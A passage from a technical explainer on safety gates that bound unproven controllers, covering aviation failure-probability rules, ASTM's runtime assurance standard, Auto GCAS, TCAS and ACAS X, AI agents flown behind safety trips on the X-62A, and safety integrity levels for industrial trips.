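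ACAS could still reduce the total risk if such situations are rare enough. To show that, Ladkin would list the kinds of situation, multiply the risk in each by how often it arises, and add the results. The safety case did not include this calculation. Ladkin concludes only that EUROCONTROL had not shown that flights with ACAS were safe, not that they were unsafe. The objection applies to any gate that can act at the wrong moment, including one that pulls an aircraft up into the path of another. The safety case for such a gate has to count the accidents the gate might cause as well as those it prevents.

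### Worse effects must be rarer

For the aircraft itself, the main requirement on system failures is rule 25.1309, which has the same number in the American and European regulations for large aeroplanes. It bases the permitted probability of a failure on the worst effect that failure could have. The regulators' guidance gives the figures, and the last column shows the design assurance level that normally goes with each effect.

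| Worst effect | Typical meaning | Greatest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | One in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant extra work for the crew, possible injuries | One in 100,000 | C |
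| Minor | Slight extra work or inconvenience | One in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each failure a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

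Suppose an engineer fits a large cargo aeroplane with an unproven autopilot and adds a gate that prevents descent below 500 feet except for landing. A crash then requires the autopilot to command a dive and the gate to fail to stop it. If the autopilot commands such a dive once in 10,000 hours, the gate may fail on one such occasion in 100,000.

Nobody could defend the first figure, one in 10,000, for an autopilot that keeps changing. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a design error in software produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions arise, so certification does not assign software a failure rate. A cautious analyst would therefore assume that a dive command may come at any time, in which case the gate alone has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit.

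The ban on single failures then requires at least two channels, each with its own sensor and computer. If each fails without warning in one flight hour in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour in 10 billion. But suppose one failure in every thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as ice blocking both air-pressure ports. Both then fail together in about one hour in 100 million, which is ten times the permitted rate.

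### From the hazard to the code

Two guidelines from the standards body SAE International describe how to produce this argument. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, and ARP4754B covers the development process around it. SAE issued the current editions of both in 2023.

Analysts start the assessment before the equipment is designed, by asking what could go wrong. For the gate, they would ask at least what happens if it fails to pull up, pulls up unnecessarily, or stops working without an alert. They classify each effect and turn it into a requirement. In a preliminary assessment, they then check whether the proposed architecture could meet the requirements, often with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the accident. They repeat the check in the final assessment with data from the finished system.

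ARP4761A also describes searches for shared causes of failure. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that a single leak or fire could damage together, consider outside events such as lightning or a burst tyre, and look for shared parts, software or maintenance errors. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is valid only if engineers find no important shared cause.

ARP4754B connects the assessment to the design. Engineers have to validate each requirement (show that it is the right one) and verify it (show that the system meets it). For the gate, they would validate the 500-foot limit by checking whether it leaves enough room for hills and trees missing from the map, and verify it by checking whether the aeroplane stays above 500 feet. Validation also depends on the hazard classification. For the Boeing 737 MAX, which a later section covers, the assessment was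 wrong about how crews would respond to a false activation.

The process also assigns the design assurance levels in the table. When a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, the guidelines let developers assign level A to one and as low as level C to the other, or level B to both. If the two functions were an AI system and a gate around it, neither could be assigned level E.

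DO-178C, the software standard from the American body RTCA, sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. The objectives cover plans, requirements, reviews, tests and the control of changes. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and explain any code that serves no requirement.

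The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose the gate pulls the aircraft up when it is low, it is descending, and the height reading is valid. Level C requires tests that run every instruction. Level B also requires tests that make the whole condition true and tests that make it false. At level A, the tests must also show that each of the three parts can change the result by itself. That takes four tests here, one with all three parts true and three with a different part false each time.

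DO-178C therefore provides strong evidence that the gate's code does what its requirements state and little else. It does not yield a failure rate or check whether 500 feet is the right figure. It is also poorly suited to neural networks, because a test can run every instruction in a network's code without revealing much about its behaviour, which depends on numbers learned from data.

### ASTM's standard for a gate

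For software that cannot go through this process, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the standards body ASTM International, allows the designer to surround an unproven function with proven parts. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It replaced a first edition from 2017, and ASTM still listed it as the current edition in June 2026.

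ASTM calls the proposing controller the "complex function" and places four parts around it. The complex function can be a neural network, a part bought from the car industry or a person. In one ASTM example, based on the Auto GCAS system described in the next section, it is the pilot.

The input manager checks all data before the other parts use it. It first removes impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It then compares independent measurements using known models of behaviour. For example, if the pressure altimeter shows a climb while the satellite receiver shows a descent, at least one is wrong. The input manager must also report the accuracy and age of each output, which the braking calculations in the previous section require.

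The safety monitor selects which function controls the aircraft, using two boundaries. The outer one is the limit the aircraft must not cross, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor must act. Suppose the cargo aeroplane is descending at 50 feet per second towards a 500-foot limit. It loses 50 feet in the one second needed to detect the problem and switch, and another 150 feet while pulling up. With a 50-foot margin, the trigger threshold is 750 feet. At 100 feet per second, the aeroplane loses 100 feet during the delay and 600 feet in the same pull-up, so the threshold rises to 1,250 feet. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

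The switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft's controls. Only the monitor may operate the switch, and exactly one function must be in control at every moment. The designer also has to prevent a dangerous jolt when control passes from one function to the other.

The recovery function is the fallback. It must use only checked data, be ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within the outer boundary. If an aircraft has several recovery functions, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them.

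The designer also has to calculate where the arrangement works. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the coverage is

(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

The aircraft may use the arrangement only inside this set, so at least one recovery function and one monitor always work. But the formula does not check that the working monitor can trigger the working recovery. In a narrow valley, for example, the only safe recovery might be a straight climb, while the only working monitor might order a turn. The formula would still count the valley as covered. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, states more carefully that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery.

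The safety assessment sets the assurance level for all four parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would normally need level A, the parts that bound it need level A. The complex function needs no assurance level, and its developers can update it after certification with little or no new approval work. This is the standard's main attraction for AI and the main point of dispute about it.

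### NASA's stricter recommendations

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a report for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) agree with most of the ASTM standard but would still hold the watched function to its own assurance obligations. They argue that the combined system must be safe, and that assurance work on the watched function protects against unforeseen harmful interactions.

Their position is safer, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a gate fails on one demand in 100,000. If the autopilot orders a dangerous dive every 10,000 hours, the crash rate is one in a billion hours. If it does so every 10 hours, the rate with the same gate is one in a million hours. ASTM partly agrees, since it advises against using a gate to make up for a poorly designed function. But applicants with an AI system will find this position harder to satisfy, because the conventional process for showing that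 a function is well designed does not suit machine learning. Brat and Pai concede that runtime assurance leaves some of machine learning's problems unanswered. A later section covers the EASA and FAA guidance intended to fill the gap.

Their report gives five characteristics of a trustworthy gate. It should be simple, so that it is easier to specify and validate than the function it monitors. It should be benign, doing nothing unintended and not interfering harmfully. Ladkin found this property missing from the argument about ACAS. The gate should also be realizable, with a valid specification that engineers can implement, and verifiable, so that they can show with high confidence that they have implemented it correctly. It should be dependable, which includes being available on demand, tolerating disturbances and resisting tampering.

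Brat and Pai give independence more attention than the ASTM standard does. The conditions that make the watched function fail must not also disable the monitor or the fallback. Brat and Pai ask for independence "to the extent possible", since a gate and the function it watches must at least share an aircraft. They also require engineers to identify and manage any remaining dependencies.

Another recommendation is that engineers verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. This is the safe-set condition from the previous section. Tests that always start the pull-up from level flight would not satisfy it, because the monitor will trigger the pull-up when the aircraft is already diving, perhaps while banked or heavily loaded.

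Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false alarms. But every false alarm hands control to the fallback, and a gate that does this often may no longer be benign. ASTM leaves the designer to set the acceptable rate of false alarms.

### A regulated fence for drones

The approval process for drones includes a gate of this kind. Operators of medium-risk drone flights in Europe use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that an international group of aviation regulators developed. SORA scales the requirements to the danger of each operation, so a small drone over empty fields needs less evidence than a large one near a town.

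The operator defines two zones. The operational volume contains the planned flight and some room for correcting mistakes. The ground risk buffer surrounds that volume and is where the drone may come down if it leaves it. Containment requirements are meant to keep the drone from going beyond the buffer and reaching people or air traffic that the assessment did not allow for.

SORA's second edition requires enhanced containment where the neighbouring area is more dangerous. The probability that the drone leaves the operational volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. No single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and developers must follow a recognised standard for any software or electronics whose errors could directly take it there. Version 2.5, from 2024, grades containment as low, medium or high. The one-in-10,000 limit is 100,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures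 of an airliner, but leaving the volume is not yet an accident, because the drone carries nobody and still has to cross the buffer.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study that used ASTM's architecture as a geofence for a cargo drone called ALAADy. A monitor compares the drone's position with the permitted area, and if the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

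The buffer's width is calculated in much the same way as the float switch's position. A drone that leaves the volume at 25 metres per second and a height of 120 metres travels 50 metres if the system takes two seconds to cut the motors. It then travels about another 125 metres horizontally as it falls, ignoring air resistance and wind, so the buffer has to be at least 175 metres wide. SORA's simplest rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the drone is high, would give only 120 metres.

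The fence also needs an accurate position for the drone. If the autopilot and the fence use the same satellite receiver, a false signal can lead the drone out of the volume without triggering the fence. To meet the single-failure requirement, the operator needs a second source of position or an independent way to end the flight, such as an observer with a separate radio link that cuts the motors.

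## Protective systems flown on aircraft, and what they have achieved

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in a hard turn, and their aircraft flies into the ground. Since September 2014 the US Air Force has protected F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system takes the controls shortly before impact, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground.

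### Why earlier warnings failed

Engineers had already given the F-16 six systems that warned pilots of possible collisions with the ground. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning. The warnings also often sounded too early, which annoyed pilots and led them to ignore the systems or switch them off.

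A nuisance activation is one that nobody needed. Nuisance activations easily outnumber useful ones because situations that need the system are rare. Suppose a pilot is about to hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours, and the warning sounds needlessly once in 1,000. A pilot who flies 2,000 hours will then hear about two false warnings and probably no true ones.

A warning that sounds at a fixed height is especially prone to this problem. A jet that pulls up at five g uses about one g to offset gravity and four to bend its path. At 250 metres per second, it follows a circle with a radius *r* of about 1,600 metres. Pulling out of a dive at angle *θ*, it loses *r* × (1 − cos *θ*) of height, which is about 25 metres for a 10-degree dive and 800 metres for a 60-degree dive. A trigger at 25 metres would therefore come too late in a steep dive, but raising it to 800 metres would interrupt nearly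 all low flying.

### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

AFRL therefore based the trigger on time to impact. The system works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the software locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
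4. If that path would touch the profile, it commands the recovery.

This is the monitor's test from the Simplex architecture, with a single recovery manoeuvre as the fallback.

To set the timing, AFRL had pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns reported that they did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team designed the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too little for a pilot but enough for a computer. It therefore activates after pilots would have turned away by themselves but before recovery becomes impossible. Pilots see converging chevrons on their display before the system takes over. They can override it or pull harder than it does, and the first pilot it saved pulled seven g.

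Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation without setting it off.
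3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to keep it from hitting the ground.

Preventing collisions ranks last because a system that threw aircraft out of control would kill pilots who had been in no danger, and pilots would switch off a system that disrupted their attacks, as they had switched off the warnings. With this ranking, the system may fail to prevent some crashes that an earlier trigger would have prevented.

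The pull-up can do harm if another aircraft is overhead. AFRL's companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions can choose among nine manoeuvres, including one that pushes the nose down. The two systems' commands might conflict, which is the problem of incompatible limits described earlier, so combining the systems meant ranking the commands.

### Counting the pilots saved

AFRL finished its development tests in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were typical of real demands, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than about one in 560 demands.

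Auto GCAS was later needed in real emergencies. In one, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than eight g, and the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled it up.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The total is undated, but AFRL's earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft already included a save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's count, also undated, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. All three pilot totals exceed the 10 lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

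Calculating a failure rate requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of saves. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this kind that kill pilots. Taken at face value, that is one failure in 50 demands, which is excellent when trained pilots rarely create a demand. The same failure rate would not be good enough for the unproven autopilot in the previous section, which commanded a fatal dive once in 10,000 hours. With a gate that failed on one demand in 50, the aeroplane would crash about once in 500,000 hours.

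The Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s based on a flawed analysis of accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003, he found that the study had not accounted for hours flown. He obtained the flying hours, calculated accident rates and found that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all.

The system is spreading to other fleets. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes low flights through West Virginia to check for false warnings. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will fit it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*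 (2026).

### Collision advice for airliners

Auto GCAS can wait until the last second because a computer flies the recovery. A system that only advises pilots must alert them sooner, when its predictions are less certain, so it produces more nuisance alerts.

The ACAS equipment in most airliners is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. Its successor is ACAS X. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that both systems first alert the pilots to nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, they then issue a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster.

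TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. If the time to their closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both too small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. When both aircraft carry TCAS, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft move apart.

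Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. The worldwide collision rate for jet airliners fell almost a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar, transponders and procedures improved over the same period, so the fall is not due to TCAS alone.

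As traffic grew denser, TCAS gave more nuisance alerts, especially near busy airports. Engineers struggled to fix this because the system's many rules interact, so a small change to one could alter the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were hard to predict.

### Advice from a table of costs

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For vertical advice, the table describes an encounter by five quantities: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. For each combination *s* and each possible advisory *a* (including none), it stores an expected cost:

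*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s*′ next. The sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is taken over the advisories available in each. A computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In flight, the system looks up the cost of each advisory and chooses the one with the lowest. Because sensors are imperfect, it first averages each advisory's cost over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability.

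The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that these penalties are 10,000 and 5. If an alert would cut the chance of collision from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 without the alert and 5 + 1 = 6 with it, so the system alerts. If an alert would cut the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 1 without the alert and 5.1 with it, so the system stays silent. The table therefore contains an explicit trade-off between nuisance alerts and collisions, and someone has to justify the numbers behind it.

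Some of the resulting behaviour looks strange. The table gives no advice when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. When two aircraft are level at nearly the same height but still some way apart, it gives no advice until it is clearer which will end up higher.

### Simulated encounters, proofs and flight tests

Real near-collisions are too rare to test a system on, so engineers simulate them. For ACAS X, they fitted statistical models of how aircraft behave during encounters to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One model generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another moves them forward step by step. Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system and count how often the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Dividing the count with the system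 by the count without it gives the risk ratio, which regulators accept internationally as a measure of safety.

If an event has a probability of one in a billion per encounter, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to measure it. They therefore generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and correct the results for this afterwards. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program searches for the most likely ways the system could fail. Both methods depend on the encounter model, which can go out of date as new kinds of aircraft and traffic appear.

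Sampling can also miss a failure, whereas formal verification covers every case under stated assumptions. Researchers have applied several formal verification methods to collision avoidance. One line of work began when researchers compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network to save memory, and it became one of the first applications of neural network verification. Verification tools can check, for example, that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Such a proof shows that the advice is in the right direction in the states it covers, but not that the pilots will follow it.

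The team tested the airliner version of ACAS X in 279 scripted encounters in flight and found several performance issues. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes.

### Getting regulators to accept it

Collision avoidance has to work the same way everywhere, so regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions had to agree on a common standard. ACAS X also had to coordinate with TCAS, which will remain in service for years. Each change to the logic required rerunning the simulations, and tuning took 15 months. Regulators then had to approve the equipment, its installation on each aircraft type, and the procedures for pilots and controllers.

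The ACAS X standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so manufacturers do not have to translate hundreds of rules, and updating the system means loading a new table. Katz and colleagues regard the acceptance of an optimised table as a significant step, but expect neural networks to require new approval processes.

Approval also applies only to a particular operating domain. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. TCAS performed as intended. A version of ACAS X now in development extends collision avoidance to helicopters.

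### AI agents behind safety trips

Regulators could examine the ACAS X table before anyone relied on it, but engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California change the AI between flights and rely on the gate around it.

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it installed AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that a trip can be "disconcerting" because at first things still seem to be going wrong, but that none of the AI tests was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

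AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one team's agent for another's in minutes. They could also revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. This raised no airworthiness issues, which an official quoted by AFRL credited to the safety trips. Engineers can replace the agent for the same reason they can replace the solvent tank's filling program.

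In 2023, AI agents fought mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. DO-178C would have required new tracing and testing for every such change. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

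The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips acted or the agents broke the rules of the exercise. Shield AI (2025), which developed one of the agents, describes "near-zero" safety violations as a priority and mentions strict criteria for stopping an engagement.

These flights also had a narrow operating domain. The fights took place over a restricted military range, and test pilots in the cockpit were the last fallback. An uncrewed aircraft with the same safety trips would need a recovery that reaches a safe state without a pilot. The Air Force flew the X-62A as a research aircraft, so the programme produced no civil certificate that another applicant could cite. The limits also do not cover everything that matters to the people on board. An officer who rode along while an AI practised evading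 missiles in 2025 called the flight "extremely nauseating", according to Aerospace America.

### Barrier functions on the same aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safeguard on the X-62A that lets the pilot keep flying at the edge of the limits, whereas a safety trip ends the experiment. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

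The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. As in the method of Ames and colleagues, the margin *m* is the smallest clearance from any limit along that manoeuvre, and here it also reflects whether the aircraft would complete the turn. The filter then mixes the pilot's command *p* with the fallback's command *k*:

*u* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* + *λ* × *k*, where *λ* = e^(−*βm*)

The designer chooses *β*, a positive number. Far from any limit, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, where *m* is zero, *λ* is one and the fallback flies the aircraft. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second and the fallback would roll away at 20. With *λ* at 0.25, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at 25 degrees per second. With *λ* at 0.75, it rolls away at 5. Unlike the usual barrier filter, this one doesn't solve a quadratic program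 or use derivatives of the margin, which would take a lot of computation for a model with eight state variables.

The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g, separately and in combination. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it turned away from the forbidden area even when the pilot commanded a roll towards it.

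Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. They enforced that limit by capping the commanded g instead of using a barrier. They assumed that the aircraft would follow the command with a simple lag, but it overshot. A margin on the cap or a better model of the actuators would address this. Even 14 successes with no limit exceeded would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in five.

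The flights revealed other weaknesses. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and fallback. The filter also intervened relatively far from the floor, which a pilot might regard as a nuisance activation. The model did not account for wind or give the filter control of airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. An aircraft that flies too slowly cannot complete the turn on which the calculation depends. All the dangerous commands came from a person, so the tests do not show how the filter would perform with an AI agent that changes its commands faster or less predictably.

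The Air Force returned to testing AI agents in April 2026. Over eight flights, the X-62A autonomously intercepted a real T-38 training jet 27 times, using live infrared data (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). In a parallel programme, the school installed another company's agent and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team completed all ground testing for both programmes within three months, but gives no figures for how well the new rules worked.

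## Safety trips in industrial plants

Most industrial plants can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, so their protective functions are usually trips, which shut a valve or cut the power when a pressure, temperature or level passes its limit. A float switch on a solvent tank is a simple trip. A refinery has many trips that are more elaborate, and industry standards require engineers to calculate how often each will fail to act when a limit is passed.

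### Why the trip has its own equipment

Engineers call such a trip a safety instrumented function. It has a sensor that measures the dangerous quantity, a logic solver (usually a special-purpose computer) that compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that brings the plant to a safe state. Together they form a gate whose fallback is the shutdown. A plant's safety instrumented system consists of all these functions and their hardware.

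The proposing controller is the plant's ordinary automation, which engineers call the basic process control system. HSE's *Functional safety* explains that companies normally design this system for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, and that its failure can often lead to accidents.

Suppose the control system of a chemical reactor holds the pressure at 6 bar by adjusting a feed valve. If the trip used the same pressure sensor and valve, a faulty sensor or a valve jammed open could disable both systems, as the shared float switch did in the tank example. The trip therefore needs its own sensor, logic solver and valve. Separation also lets staff adjust the control system without rechecking the trip each time.

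### The standards and the four integrity levels

The general standard for electrical and electronic protective systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power stations.

IEC 61511 organises the work as a safety life cycle:

1. Analyse the hazards and decide how much risk reduction the plant needs.
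2. Divide that reduction between trips and other measures.
3. Specify what each trip must do and how reliably.
4. Design and build the trips.
5. Install them and confirm that they meet the specification.
6. Operate, maintain and periodically test them.
7. Control every modification.
8. Take them out of service safely.

The second step assigns each trip a safety integrity level (SIL). If a trip must act no more than once a year, the SIL sets a maximum for its average probability of failure on demand. If it must act more often or continuously, the SIL sets a maximum for its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

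| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

These figures cover random hardware failures. As in aviation, engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for mistakes in the software or the specification, so each level also requires development work of matching quality and a minimum amount of redundancy. A trip with a calculated failure probability of 1 in 5,000 does not reach SIL 3 if the development of its logic solver met only the SIL 1 requirements.

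The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of a third edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text clarifies how the scope applies to AI, human factors and security, but confines the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers elsewhere for further guidance. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures. For process plants, IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with an amendment from 2017.

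### How reliable the reactor's trip must be

Engineers often set the target for a trip using layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often the initial failure occurs, multiply that frequency by the chance that each independent layer of protection fails to stop it, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency of the accident.

Suppose the reactor's pressure control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm then tells an operator to shut the feed, and the alarm and operator together fail 1 time in 10. The company will tolerate one rupture in 100,000 years. If *P* is the trip's probability of failure on demand, then

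0.1 × 0.1 × *P* ≤ 0.00001

so *P* can be at most 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The company has to justify each number. For the first, IEC 61511 does not allow analysts to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. If an AI sets the operating point, the company has to justify this figure again, as a later section explains.

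The figure for the alarm assumes that the alarm has its own sensor and that the operator knows what to do and has enough time to do it. If the alarm used the same sensor that gave the control system a wrong reading, it would not sound. The trip would then have to act ten times as often and could be allowed to fail only 1 time in 10,000.

Sharing a sensor between the control system and the trip would be worse still. Suppose half of the control failures come from a sensor stuck at a low reading, and the trip uses that same sensor. Even with an independent alarm, the reactor would rupture about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. Improving the trip's logic solver or valve would not lower this rate.

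The required failure probability of 0.001 is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An order for "a SIL 2 trip" would allow the supplier to deliver one that fails almost 1 time in 100, nearly ten times too often. The company should therefore specify either SIL 3 or the 0.001 limit.

### One channel fails the target

A channel is one complete set of sensor, logic solver and valve. Some channel failures are obvious at once. A broken wire may shut the reactor down needlessly, which costs money but leaves it safe. The failures that matter here are dangerous and undetected, such as a valve that has seized open, which goes unnoticed because the reactor runs normally until the valve has to close.

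Staff find such failures with a proof test, which operates the trip on purpose. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* the time between tests. Straight after a successful test, the channel works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has failed is about *λt*, so it rises from zero to *λT* just before the next test. The average is half of that:

*P* = *λT*/2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives this formula for trips that have to act at most once a year and at most twice per test interval. It also assumes that repairs are quick compared with that interval. The reactor's trip has to act about once in 100 years, so it qualifies easily.

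With one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours),

*P* = 0.000001 × 8,760/2 = 0.0044

One channel therefore fails about 1 time in 230. This is within the SIL 2 band, but more than four times the permitted 0.001. The reactor would rupture about once in 23,000 years. The company could keep the single channel if it tested it every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks), but each test interrupts production and gives staff another chance to leave something in the wrong state.

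### Two channels pass, but common causes dominate

The company could instead install two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down alone. If they failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time *t* would be (*λt*)². Averaged over the interval, this is (*λT*)²/3. Squaring the single-channel average would give (*λT*)²/4, which is too low because each channel's chance of having failed is highest at the same time, just before the next test.

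Real channels also have common-cause failures, such as residue that blocks both pressure connections. Engineers write *β* for the share of a channel's failures that come from such causes. Then

*P* = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2

The first term is the chance that the channels fail separately. The second treats the common causes as a single channel that fails at the rate *βλ*. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the full formula, which also covers repair times and failures that automatic diagnostics detect. The full formula reduces to this one when both are negligible.

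With *β* = 0.1, the terms are

(0.9 × 0.00876)²/3 = 0.00002

0.1 × 0.00876/2 = 0.00044

The total is 0.00046, which meets the target. Common causes account for about 95 per cent of the total. The table compares this design with alternatives, all tested once a year.

| Design | Share of common-cause failures | Probability of failure on demand | One rupture in | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
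| One channel | – | 0.0044 | 23,000 years | No |
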